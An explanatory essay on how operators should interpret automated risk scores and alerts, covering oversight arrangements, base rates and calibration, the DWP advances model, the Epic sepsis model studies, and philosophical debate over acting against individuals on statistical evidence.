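# Acting on machine signals: how people should read automated scores and alerts, and who is morally responsible for the decision

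## How scores, thresholds and alerts reach the person who decides

A risk score is a number a computer system gives a case to express how likely or how serious something is, such as a hospital patient developing a dangerous infection or an insurance claim being false. Hospitals, insurers, police forces, employers and benefits agencies have more cases than their staff can examine closely, and many use scores to pick out the ones a person should look at. The organisation sets a threshold, and when a score passes it, the system sends an alert that the case needs a person's attention. Scores and alerts are both signals, meaning outputs for a person to take into account. At least formally, that person makes the decision.

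The developer is the company or team that builds the system. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use and sets the working conditions around it. The operator is the person who receives the signal and decides what to do, such as a nurse, a claims handler or a custody sergeant. One body can be both developer and deployer, as when a government department builds its own tool.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system of this kind. People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for those of working age, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a machine-learning classifier, assesses these requests for risk before any money is paid. According to *Counsel*, a magazine for barristers, the model was trained on DWP's data on past fraudulent claims for advances. It gives each claimant a risk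 score, and DWP staff review requests that score above the threshold.

The number of advances explains the appeal of screening requests with a model. DWP provided 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024 to 2025, worth £0.8 billion in total, according to the fairness assessment of its *Universal Credit Advances Model*. A DWP letter in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that staff rejected only around 7,000 requests over three years after the model flagged them, which directly saved less than £5 million. If the other years resembled 2024 to 2025, that is about one rejection for every 600 advances. DWP adds that wider improvements to its controls indirectly prevented considerably more fraud.

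### One claim, followed through the chain

In an invented example, a man applies to an agency for housing support. His bank account is three weeks old, and the phone number on his form already appears on someone else's claim. He could be a fraudster running several claims at once, or he could have just left his wife and be sleeping at his brother's.

The agency's system compares his details with its records and gives the claim a fraud score. The score passes the threshold, so an alert appears in a caseworker's queue. She can ignore the alert and let the payment run, telephone the claimant to ask about the account and the number, or stop the payment. He misses his rent if she stops an honest claim, and the agency loses the money and may never find out if she lets a false one through.

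| Link | What happens to this claim | Who makes a choice, and about what |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The system takes in the form, the bank details and records of earlier claims | The deployer chooses which records to supply and which past claims to count as fraud; the developer chooses which details to use |
| Score | The system computes a number for the claim | The developer chooses the method and what the number stands for |
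| Threshold | The number turns out to be high enough | The deployer chooses the level, sometimes by leaving the developer's default in place |
| Alert | A message appears in the caseworker's queue | The developer designs the message; the deployer chooses who receives it, and how many each person receives |
| Operator | The caseworker reads the alert and perhaps the file | The deployer chooses her training, her time and her authority; she chooses how closely to look |
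| Action | She ignores the alert, telephones or stops the payment | The operator chooses, within rules that the deployer wrote |
| Consequence | The claimant has his money or goes without | The deployer chooses how long a stop lasts, how he can contest it and whether he gets arrears |

By the time the caseworker makes her own choice, other people have settled which claimants she will meet and what she will know about them. One of the larger choices, where earlier staff looked for fraud, is hidden in the first row of the table. A system that learns from past fraud has only the cases those staff found and recorded, so if they looked harder at some kinds of claimant than at others, the imbalance passes into the score.

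The agency also chooses the threshold. Lowering it catches more fraud but disturbs more honest people. The data can't determine the right level, because that depends on how bad the agency thinks each kind of error is and, in practice, on how many caseworkers it can afford. The agency pays claims that score below the threshold without anyone reading them, so no one reviews a fraudulent claim that scores low.

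Deployers also differ in what they let the operator see. The British campaign group Foxglove spent three years investigating a DWP algorithm for benefit-fraud investigations. Its *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that a caseworker reviews every case but does not see the risk score. Hiding the score keeps staff from relying on it, but also from knowing whether a claim barely passed the threshold or is far above it. The invented agency shows the caseworker the score.

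Departments tend to describe only the final stage of the process, when a person reviews the system's output. In Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, a DWP spokesperson says that the tool "does not replace human judgement" and that a caseworker will always look at all available information. That may well be accurate, but it leaves out the earlier stages. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, warns deployers against a common false assumption, that no automated decision takes place so long as a human supervises. The EDPS points out that a suggestion on a screen is already the product of several automated steps, in which the system has selected the relevant data and drawn inferences from them.

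### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe a person's place in such a chain in terms of a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information and something happens as a result. A person is *in the loop* if they must approve each decision before it takes effect. They are *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while they monitor it and may intervene. They are *out of the loop* if the system acts and nobody approves or watches. These terms are also common in the debate over autonomous weapons.

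At the invented agency, the caseworker is in the loop because no payment stops until she stops it. If the agency let the system stop payments itself and gave her a running list of stopped claims, any of which she could release, she would be on the loop. If the agency then removed the list and claimants could only appeal, she would be out of the loop.

Labels such as "human in the loop" apply to particular actions, not to whole systems. In the invented agency, a person decides whether to stop a payment, but the system pays low-scoring claims without human review. An official could truthfully say that a person makes every decision to stop a claim, even though no person sees most claims.

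A label such as "in the loop" also doesn't show how much the person contributes. A caseworker who presses "stop" at every alert without opening the file is in the loop by definition. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation", and EDPS concludes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the decision is automated and organise oversight accordingly. In a checklist, EDPS (2026) asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter arrangements where it is low.

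Operators on the loop often also rely on the system to hand over unusual cases, which it will do only if the developer has built in a way to detect them. EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should pass a claim to a person when the claimant's income records conflict with his declared income. That alert would mean that the claim does not fit the system's categories, whereas the alert on the invented caseworker's screen means that the claim resembles past fraud. An operator who confuses the two will suspect fraud when the system has only failed to classify the claim.

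### Signals that inform, recommend or act

The wording of a signal and its default action matter as much as the operator's place in the loop. If the screen shows only that the claimant's telephone number appears on another claim, the signal is information, and the caseworker has to work out what it implies. If it shows "stop this payment", the signal is a recommendation. If it shows "this payment will stop at noon on Friday unless you release it", the caseworker has moved from in the loop to on the loop, because the system will act unless she prevents it.

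These arrangements differ most in what happens when the caseworker does nothing. If the caseworker is off sick on Friday, the payment continues under the first two and stops under the third. By choosing the default, the deployer has in effect decided what happens to every claim that nobody reads.

An alert falls between informing and recommending. It reports that a score has passed a threshold, but in a fraud team's queue it also suggests that something is wrong with the claim and that somebody should act. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, faced this ambiguity after it introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool in 2017. The tool sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, while officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation. EDPS reports that in practice the officers frequently followed the algorithm, and treats this as an instance of automation bias,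 the tendency to follow a system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking other evidence. Frequent agreement alone would not prove automation bias, since the officers and the algorithm might often both have been right. But it does show that officially describing a signal as support is poor evidence of how operators use it.

### Where the arrangement came from

The habit of leaving sifting to machines and judgement to people is older than the computers that now do the sifting. In 1951 ten American psychologists led by Paul Fitts, of Ohio State University, planned a programme of research on air traffic control. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) listed eleven statements about what people and machines each did better. People were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant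 facts from a large long-term store, reasoning from examples to a general rule (induction) and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and computation, and doing many things at once.

On a literal reading of the list, a designer should give each task to the person or the machine, whichever does it better. The invented agency seems to work this way, since the system goes through every claim without tiring and the caseworker exercises judgement on a few. But the 1951 list is out of date on induction. Fitts's group thought no machine could do it, and a fraud classifier now works by induction from past cases. The group did warn that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build.

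The Fitts list has since been criticized, including by Fitts himself, who later called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading", as de Winter and Dodou (2011) recount in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. Other critics object that people and computers do not have fixed strengths, because handing part of a job to a machine changes the part that remains. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) likewise starts from the premise that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a simple and broadly accurate account of which tasks engineers automate, and complain that rival approaches seldom help an engineer decide whether to automate a given task. Both sides can be right, since a list may predict well what the machine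 will take over and still leave out what happens to the person afterwards.

Fitts's group also considered automatic control with human monitoring, now called the on-the-loop arrangement, and doubted that it would work. People become bored and inattentive when little happens, and they cannot take over sensibly in an emergency unless they have been following the traffic for some time. The group proposed that, as a rule, machines should monitor people.

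Thirty-two years later, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge turned these worries into an argument about design in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where automatic equipment ran the process and an operator stood by in case of trouble. She observed that designers who think people are unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, often the hardest ones. Operators are less practiced at them than before, because manual skill fades without use and people learn a process only by working with it and seeing the results. Later operators will also lack the years of manual experience that the first operators of an automated plant can draw on.

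Bainbridge also argued that people are poor at monitoring automated systems. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, so the designer has to install an alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. She called the monitoring task impossible because, if the designer installed the computer to make up for inadequate human judgement, the operator has no sound basis for judging whether its decisions are acceptable.

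Much of this applies to the benefits agency. A recruit who has only seen claims above the threshold doesn't know, as a caseworker who once read every claim does, how often honest relatives share a telephone. She is unlikely to learn it if nobody tells her how the claims she stopped turned out. The time pressure applies less. Bainbridge's hardest cases were failures that left operators seconds or minutes, and she concluded that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. A housing claim can usually wait for a telephone call. If the caseworker has no time to make one, the reason is the agency's staffing and targets, which the agency can change.

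Organisations still give humans the final say when the stakes rise. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a 2026 column in The Straits Times, mentions Amazon's reported rule that junior and mid-level software engineers need a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. The columnist warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than no control at all.

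Whether the caseworker's control is an illusion depends on three questions. The first is how likely it is that this man is cheating, given that his score passed the threshold. The second is who is responsible if she stops the payment and he turns out to be honest: the caseworker, the agency that set her targets or the team that built the system. The third is how to make sure her decision depends on what she finds in the file and hears on the telephone.

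## What a score or an alert tells you, and what it does not

A claim that raises an alert is more likely to be fraudulent, but the alert doesn't show the caseworker how much more likely. To work that out, she needs the *base rate* (the share of all claims that are fraudulent), the *sensitivity* (the share of fraudulent claims that raise an alert), and the *false positive rate* (the share of honest claims that raise an alert).

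Suppose the invented agency receives 10,000 claims and 100 of them are fraudulent, a base rate of 1%. Its system has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The claims then divide like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or 15.4%, are correct. This share is called the *positive predictive value*. If the caseworker knows only that the claim of the man sleeping at his brother's raised an alert, the chance that he is a fraudster is also 15.4%.

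People can easily mistake the share of fraud a system catches for the chance that an alert is right. This system catches 90% of fraudulent claims, but only 15.4% of its alerts are correct. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more alerts than the fraudsters do. If the base rate were 10%, the same system would raise 900 correct alerts and 450 false ones, so two thirds of its alerts would be correct. A developer who has measured sensitivity and the false positive rate therefore can't tell a deployer what share of alerts to believe without knowing how common fraud is among the deployer's claims.

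The same arithmetic applies in hospitals. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports on an emergency-department alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert had a sensitivity of 76.4% and a false positive rate of 4.7%, close to the invented agency's figures. But only 5.8% of the alerts were correct, because severe sepsis was rarer in that department (about four patients in a thousand, on these figures) than fraud is at the agency. The system produced a median of nearly ten false alerts a day.

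### Adding the caseworker's own evidence

The calculation is shorter in odds. Before the alert, the odds of fraud are 1 to 99. An alert is 18 times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones (90% divided by 5%), a figure called the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives 18 to 99, which is 18 chances in 117, or 15.4% again.

Odds make it easy to add further evidence, because each new piece updates them by the same multiplication. Suppose the caseworker rings the landlord named on the form, and he says he has never heard of the claimant. If landlords give that answer five times as often for fraudulent claims as for honest ones, the odds of fraud rise to 90 to 99, a probability of 47.6%. If the landlord instead confirms the tenancy, and that answer is five times as common for honest claims, the probability falls to 3.5%.

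This multiplication works only if the new evidence is independent of the score. Among fraudulent claims, the landlord must be just as likely to deny knowing the claimant with an alert as without one, and the same must hold among honest claims. A telephone call to a stranger may come close to meeting this condition, but evidence from the file often won't. Suppose that, instead of calling, the caseworker notices in the file that the man's telephone number appears on someone else's claim. A shared number might also be five times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones, but the system has already used it. If it adds nothing to what went into the score, the odds stay at 18 to 99 and the probability at 15.4%.

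The caseworker who finds the shared number has only found one of the causes of the alert, though she may well feel that she has confirmed it. Whether she should now put the probability at 15.4% or 47.6% depends on which records the system used, so an operator who doesn't know its inputs can't tell whether a finding is new evidence or already reflected in the score. In many cases the evidence will partly overlap with the score, and should change her estimate by less than it would if it were entirely new.

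### Ranking cases and getting the probabilities right

The 15.4% is an average over every claim above the threshold. If the system works well, a claim just above the threshold is less likely to be fraudulent than one far above it. The caseworker in the invented agency sees each claim's score, but she can read a score of 40 as a 40% chance of fraud only if the scores have good *calibration*, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Calibration is different from *discrimination*, the ability to give fraudulent claims higher scores than honest ones.

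Researchers usually measure discrimination with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. In fraud detection, this is the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether they are accurate as probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91. If someone divided all its probabilities by 100, women almost certain to have cancer would appear to be at negligible risk, and the AUROC would still be 0.91.

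Milder versions of this happen in practice. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which other researchers had tested on two million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2, but it overestimated their risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, nearly twice the 110 that QRISK2 would select.

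A score can also underestimate risk. In *External Validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model*, Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) followed 704,764 primary care patients in three American health systems for a year. The model's score ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.815, but underestimated the risk of those who went on to overdose or be diagnosed with opioid use disorder. It classed 99.6% of patients as low risk, including 2,177 of the 2,362 who had one of these outcomes. Of the patients it classed as high risk, 6.9% had one of these outcomes.

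Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe four levels of calibration. At the weakest, the average predicted risk equals the overall rate of the event, which a system could achieve by giving everyone the same score. The second level also requires that predictions are not generally too extreme or too close to the average. At the third, ten in every hundred claims scored at 10% are fraudulent, and the caseworker needs this level if she is to read a score as a probability. The fourth requires this to hold for every combination of characteristics, such as newly separated men with three-week-old bank accounts. Van Calster and colleagues call that level utopian. Even a well-calibrated score therefore describes the group of claims that received that score, and some of those claims may have little else in common.

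### How likely is likely enough

A probability doesn't settle what to do, because the caseworker can make two mistakes and they don't cost the same. Call the probability of fraud *p*. If she acts, the claim is honest with probability 1 − *p*, and she then incurs the cost of a false positive. If she does nothing, the claim is fraudulent with probability *p*, and she incurs the cost of a miss. Acting has the lower expected cost when

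*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false positive,

and rearranging this gives the action threshold, the probability above which she should act:

*p\** = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss).

Suppose a missed fraud does 20 units of harm and a needless telephone call, which takes a few minutes of two people's time, does 1. The action threshold for a call is then 1/21, or 4.8%. Stopping an honest man's housing money may lose him his home, so suppose that does 60 units. The action threshold for stopping the payment is then 60/80, or 75%. At 15.4%, the caseworker should telephone but not stop the payment. If the landlord has never heard of the man, the probability of fraud rises to 47.6%, still well short of 75%. A second independent piece of evidence as strong as the landlord's answer would raise it to 82%.

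So an alert can justify a telephone call without justifying a stopped payment, which makes "stop this payment" a poor message for the agency's screen. A threshold low enough to make telephone calls worthwhile will raise hundreds of alerts that fall far short of justifying a stop. If staff stop payments because of the alert alone, the agency is using a threshold chosen for a minor action to justify a serious one.

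Doctors use the same reasoning, though they often state it as a ratio of errors. For the ovarian tumour model, Van Calster and colleagues report a commonly recommended threshold of 10% for choosing advanced over conservative surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries weighed the harms differently and proposed thresholds for the same model from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). Van Calster and colleagues reject the common practice of choosing the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of cases without the condition that raise no alert). That practice treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

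The formula is only as reliable as the cost estimates put into it. The housing example assumes that a telephone call always exposes a fraud. If it did so only half the time, a call would save 10 units on average instead of 20, and the action threshold would rise to 9.1%, still below 15.4%. A harder problem is that most of the harm from a wrongful stop falls on the claimant, while a miss harms the agency. Putting both on one scale hides the agency's choice of how much weight to give each. Some philosophers also deny that a statistical probability, however high, can ever justify acting against one person.

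### What a correct probability still leaves open

Even if 15.4% of the agency's alerts turn out to be correct, "correct" means only that they match frauds investigators recorded. The system learned from those records, which are a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what the agency cares about. They include confused claimants whom investigators wrote up as dishonest, and omit skilled fraudsters whom nobody suspected. If a fifth of the 90 correct alerts concern honest confusion, 72 of the 585 alerts, or 12.3%, concern fraud, though undetected frauds among the other alerts would raise that figure. A calibration test won't reveal the problem because it compares the scores with the same records.

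The figures also go out of date. If fraud becomes half as common and nothing else changes, 8.3% of alerts will be correct. The same thing happens if the false positive rate doubles, perhaps because a new shelter opens and all its residents put the office telephone number on their forms. In both cases the alert on the caseworker's screen looks the same as before. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a similar problem in medicine. A model built in a hospital where a disease is common tends to overestimate risk in one where it is rarer. They also note that patients, referrals and treatments within a single hospital change over the years.

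An average can also be right overall and wrong for a particular group. Suppose 1,000 of the agency's 10,000 claimants have recently left a partner, and 10 of them are fraudsters, the same 1% as elsewhere. Their bank accounts are new and they borrow relatives' telephones, so their false positive rate is 20%. The system catches nine of the ten fraudsters and raises 198 false alerts, so only 4.3% of the alerts in this group are correct, compared with 21.4% for everyone else. The combined figure is still 15.4%, so anyone who looks only at the total will miss the difference. For a newly separated claimant, an alert by itself falls short of the 4.8% needed to justify a telephone call.

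Finally, a claim without an alert may still be fraudulent. Of the 9,415 claims that raised no alert, ten are fraudulent, or about one in 940. That is reassuring compared with one in a hundred, but only if the system scored the claim. If a record failed to load and no score exists, the caseworker sees the same empty screen, and the probability of fraud is still 1%. Good evidence from other sources also still matters. A tip-off that is fifty times as common for fraudulent claims as for honest ones, and independent of the score, would raise the probability of fraud in a claim without an alert to about 5%, just enough to justify a call.

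### The Epic Sepsis Model

Few deployed systems have had as much outside scrutiny as a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic record software to hospitals. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the threshold for an alert.

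*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals with what happened to them over 38,455 stays in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Sepsis occurred in 843 of the stays with alerts, about 12%.

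By the arithmetic above, an alert had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, compared with 18 at the invented agency. An alert raised the probability of sepsis from 6.6% to 12%, and the absence of one lowered it only to 5.4%. Clinicians were also finding most of these patients without the model. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, 7% of all cases.

Epic's fact sheet gave a figure of 76% to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Part of the difference came from how Epic defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had used billing codes, which he thought imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Epic and the Michigan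 team had therefore measured how well the model predicted different things, and the researcher didn't accuse Epic of miscalculating.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second problem, found in a later study of 77,000 patients. Over the whole hospital stay, the model gave patients with sepsis a higher score than patients without it 87% of the time. When the researchers used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the figure fell to 62%. With only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, it was 53%, barely better than chance. The researchers suspected that the records the model used already reflected clinicians' suspicions, through the tests and treatments they had ordered. A doctor who has just ordered a culture can therefore easily mistake the alert for a second opinion, when it may partly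 reflect her own suspicion.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a more flexible statistical method, and its developers trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines suspected infection with signs of failing organs. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own patients. Three outside evaluations appeared in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, by Wong, Currey and colleagues, covered 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, by Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, covered 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, covered 31,951 visits at Tufts Medicine, near Boston.

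| Study | Version | Base rate | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2021) | 1 | 7% | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues (2026) | 2, retrained locally | 2.2–7.1% | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed for comparison) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Sepsis-3 | 2, retrained locally | 2.9% | 0.89 | 82% | 11.4% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not retrained | 3.3% | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

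All the figures in the table count each stay or visit once, however many alerts it produced. The studies used different thresholds, so the last column can't be used to rank them.

The second version ranks patients better than the first, beating it on every measure when both scored the same patients in the four health systems. It also seems to rely less on clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis. Wong and colleagues repeated their 2026 analysis using only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis), and the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues likewise found no drop in AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition when they used only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic, although it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 with only scores from before the first lactate test. But by Epic's count, more than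 100 organisations still used the original version in August 2025.

Those dates also explain a seemingly contrary result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found a pooled AUROC of only 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the underlying studies had tested first-generation models. The reply seems fair, and the figure should not be used as evidence against version 2.

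Better ranking did not let nurses read the scores as probabilities. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, and no more than half the alerts were correct at any threshold. The meaning of an alert also varied between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At that sensitivity, the false positive rate was 17% at Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth in Cleveland, so the likelihood ratio of an alert was about 3.5 at Michigan and 15 at MetroHealth. A threshold borrowed from another hospital reflects that hospital's patients.

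The proxy is better than billing codes but is still a proxy. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis and got AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.94. The share of correct alerts was 11.4% under Sepsis-3 and 5.9% under the definition used for US public health surveillance. Sepsis-3, as the four-system study applied it, counts only patients who eventually had cultures and antibiotics, so an alert for a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated would count as false. Alerts can also prompt the orders that later make a case count as sepsis, which could make a false alert count as correct. The researchers looked for a rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived and found none.

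At Tufts, sepsis alerts were right less often for patients over 69 (13.7%) than for those under 34 (22.9%), even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group. The system raised alerts for almost a third of older patients without sepsis, but for fewer than one in a hundred of the younger ones without it. The likelihood ratio of an alert was therefore about 2 for the older patients and over 40 for the younger ones, though only 54 of the younger patients had sepsis. The system missed about two thirds of those 54, so a clinician would be unwise to feel reassured by the absence of an alert for a feverish thirty-year-old.

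Some of the missing alerts had a simpler cause. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and without that test, so they had no reliable score before the illness set in. The four-system study left them out of its performance figures, so the 60% sensitivity does not apply to all patients with sepsis.

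Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting each stay once also makes the model look more accurate than it is. The usual method takes the highest score in the hours before sepsis for patients who develop it, but the highest score of the whole stay for those who don't, so the two aren't comparable. When they instead checked whether sepsis followed each hourly score within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Local retraining may explain some of the gap with other hospitals, since Mass General Brigham's retrained version reached an AUROC of 0.84 over the same eight hours. But the low share of correct alerts is not limited to Tufts. In the four health systems, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next twelve hours, and frequent false alarms can make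 people less willing to respond.

The four-system study recommends silencing repeat alerts for some hours after the first, though it notes that this can't make the alerts more accurate. At Tufts, a simulated eight-hour silence reduced the AUROC to 0.53. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often have early false alarms, and the silence after a false alarm can suppress a later, correct alert.

None of the three evaluations measured whether the alerts helped patients. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that suggests they might, but don't put much weight on it. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model, and found that the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. The study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital that has just started looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if treatment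 hasn't changed.

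## Whether statistical evidence justifies acting against one person

If each kind of mistake is as harmful as the housing example assumes, the caseworker should stop the man's payment once the probability of fraud passes 75%. If 99% of the agency's alerts were correct, she could therefore stop it as soon as an alert appeared. Many people would still think she needed something more than the alert, and courts tend to agree. Philosophers and lawyers study this hesitation through invented cases called the *proof paradoxes*, in which the probability that somebody did wrong is high and accurate, yet doesn't seem enough to justify blaming or punishing them.

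### Gatecrashers, prisoners and buses

In the gatecrasher case, a thousand people attend an event at a stadium, but only ten bought tickets. The organisers sue John, who was there. Nobody knows whether he paid, but the probability that he didn't is 99%.

The legal scholar Charles Nesson devised the prison-yard case in 1979. In it, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Each prisoner is therefore 96% likely to be guilty. Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) cites a survey in which over two thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95% or lower. By those judges' standard, a court could convict all 25 prisoners, including the innocent one.

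*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes two versions of the Blue Bus case, in which a bus causes harm. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, there is no eyewitness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will base a finding on the eyewitness's testimony but typically not on the market share. Fear of error can't explain the difference, because error is equally likely in both versions.

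The cases suggest an argument against acting on scores:

1. Blaming or punishing a person requires evidence tied to what that person did.
2. A score built from group frequencies is not tied to it in that way.
3. So a score alone cannot justify blame or punishment, however high it is.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but they are hard to assess until somebody explains what the tie is.

### What the missing tie might be

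Thomson thinks a causal connection ties evidence to a particular case. In her main example, Mrs. Smith swerves to avoid a weaving cab, hits a parked car and breaks both legs. She couldn't see the cab's colour, but Red Cab operated six of every ten cabs in town that night. If a witness said the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way. If Red Cab had held a party for its drivers that evening and it had turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain why one of the company's cabs caused the accident. Red Cab's share of the cabs neither explains the accident nor results from it.

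Thomson doesn't object to all statistical evidence. Suppose a man claims that an employer refused him a job because of his race, and shows that the racial makeup of the employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the refusal, so Thomson counts these statistics as tied to the case.

Thomson argues that a causal tie matters, even though it need not make guilt more probable, because it keeps a correct verdict from being a matter of luck. If Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, Alfred can be 95% sure that Bert will lose, but he doesn't know it and shouldn't tell Bert to throw the tickets away. If Bert loses, Alfred was right only by luck. Jurors impose a penalty by saying "guilty", and in Thomson's view they too need something that guarantees that what they say is true. The worse a mistake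 would be compared with a failure to act, the surer they must be that they have this guarantee.

On this account, whether a fraud score is tied to the man's conduct depends on what went into it. If he is running several claims, that would explain why his telephone number appears on someone else's claim. This ties the score to his conduct, but only weakly, because a borrowed telephone would explain the match equally well. If the score is high because of his age or postcode, it has no tie to his conduct. A single score can mix both sorts of input, and a caseworker who sees only the total can't separate them.

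Enoch and colleagues reject the causal theory of knowledge behind Thomson's account and propose *sensitivity* instead. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. In their example, also a lottery, someone whose ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning doesn't know from the odds alone that it lost, even after the draw. They would know if they read the winning numbers in a newspaper, even if the paper's occasional errors left the same chance of being wrong, because the paper would probably have printed the ticket's number had it won.

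Blue Bus works the same way. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses. If John had bought a ticket, the crowd would still have been almost all gatecrashers, and a court that relied on the percentage would still have found against him. The legal philosopher Michael Pardo prefers a related condition called safety. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) reject safety as a replacement for sensitivity.

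Sensitive evidence can still leave the probability of guilt far too low to justify acting against someone. If the invented agency's score relies on traces of cheating, a fraudulent claim that raised an alert would probably not have raised one had it been honest. Yet most of the agency's alerts are still false.

Other philosophers focus on the state of mind that blame requires. Buchak argues in *Belief, credence, and norms* that belief and credence (degree of confidence) respond to different features of the evidence. In one of her examples, someone steals your phone while only Jake and Barbara are in the room, and all you know is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. You should be about 91% confident that Jake did it. But you shouldn't blame him, and it would be odd to blame him at 91% strength. If blame requires believing that he did it, high confidence isn't enough.

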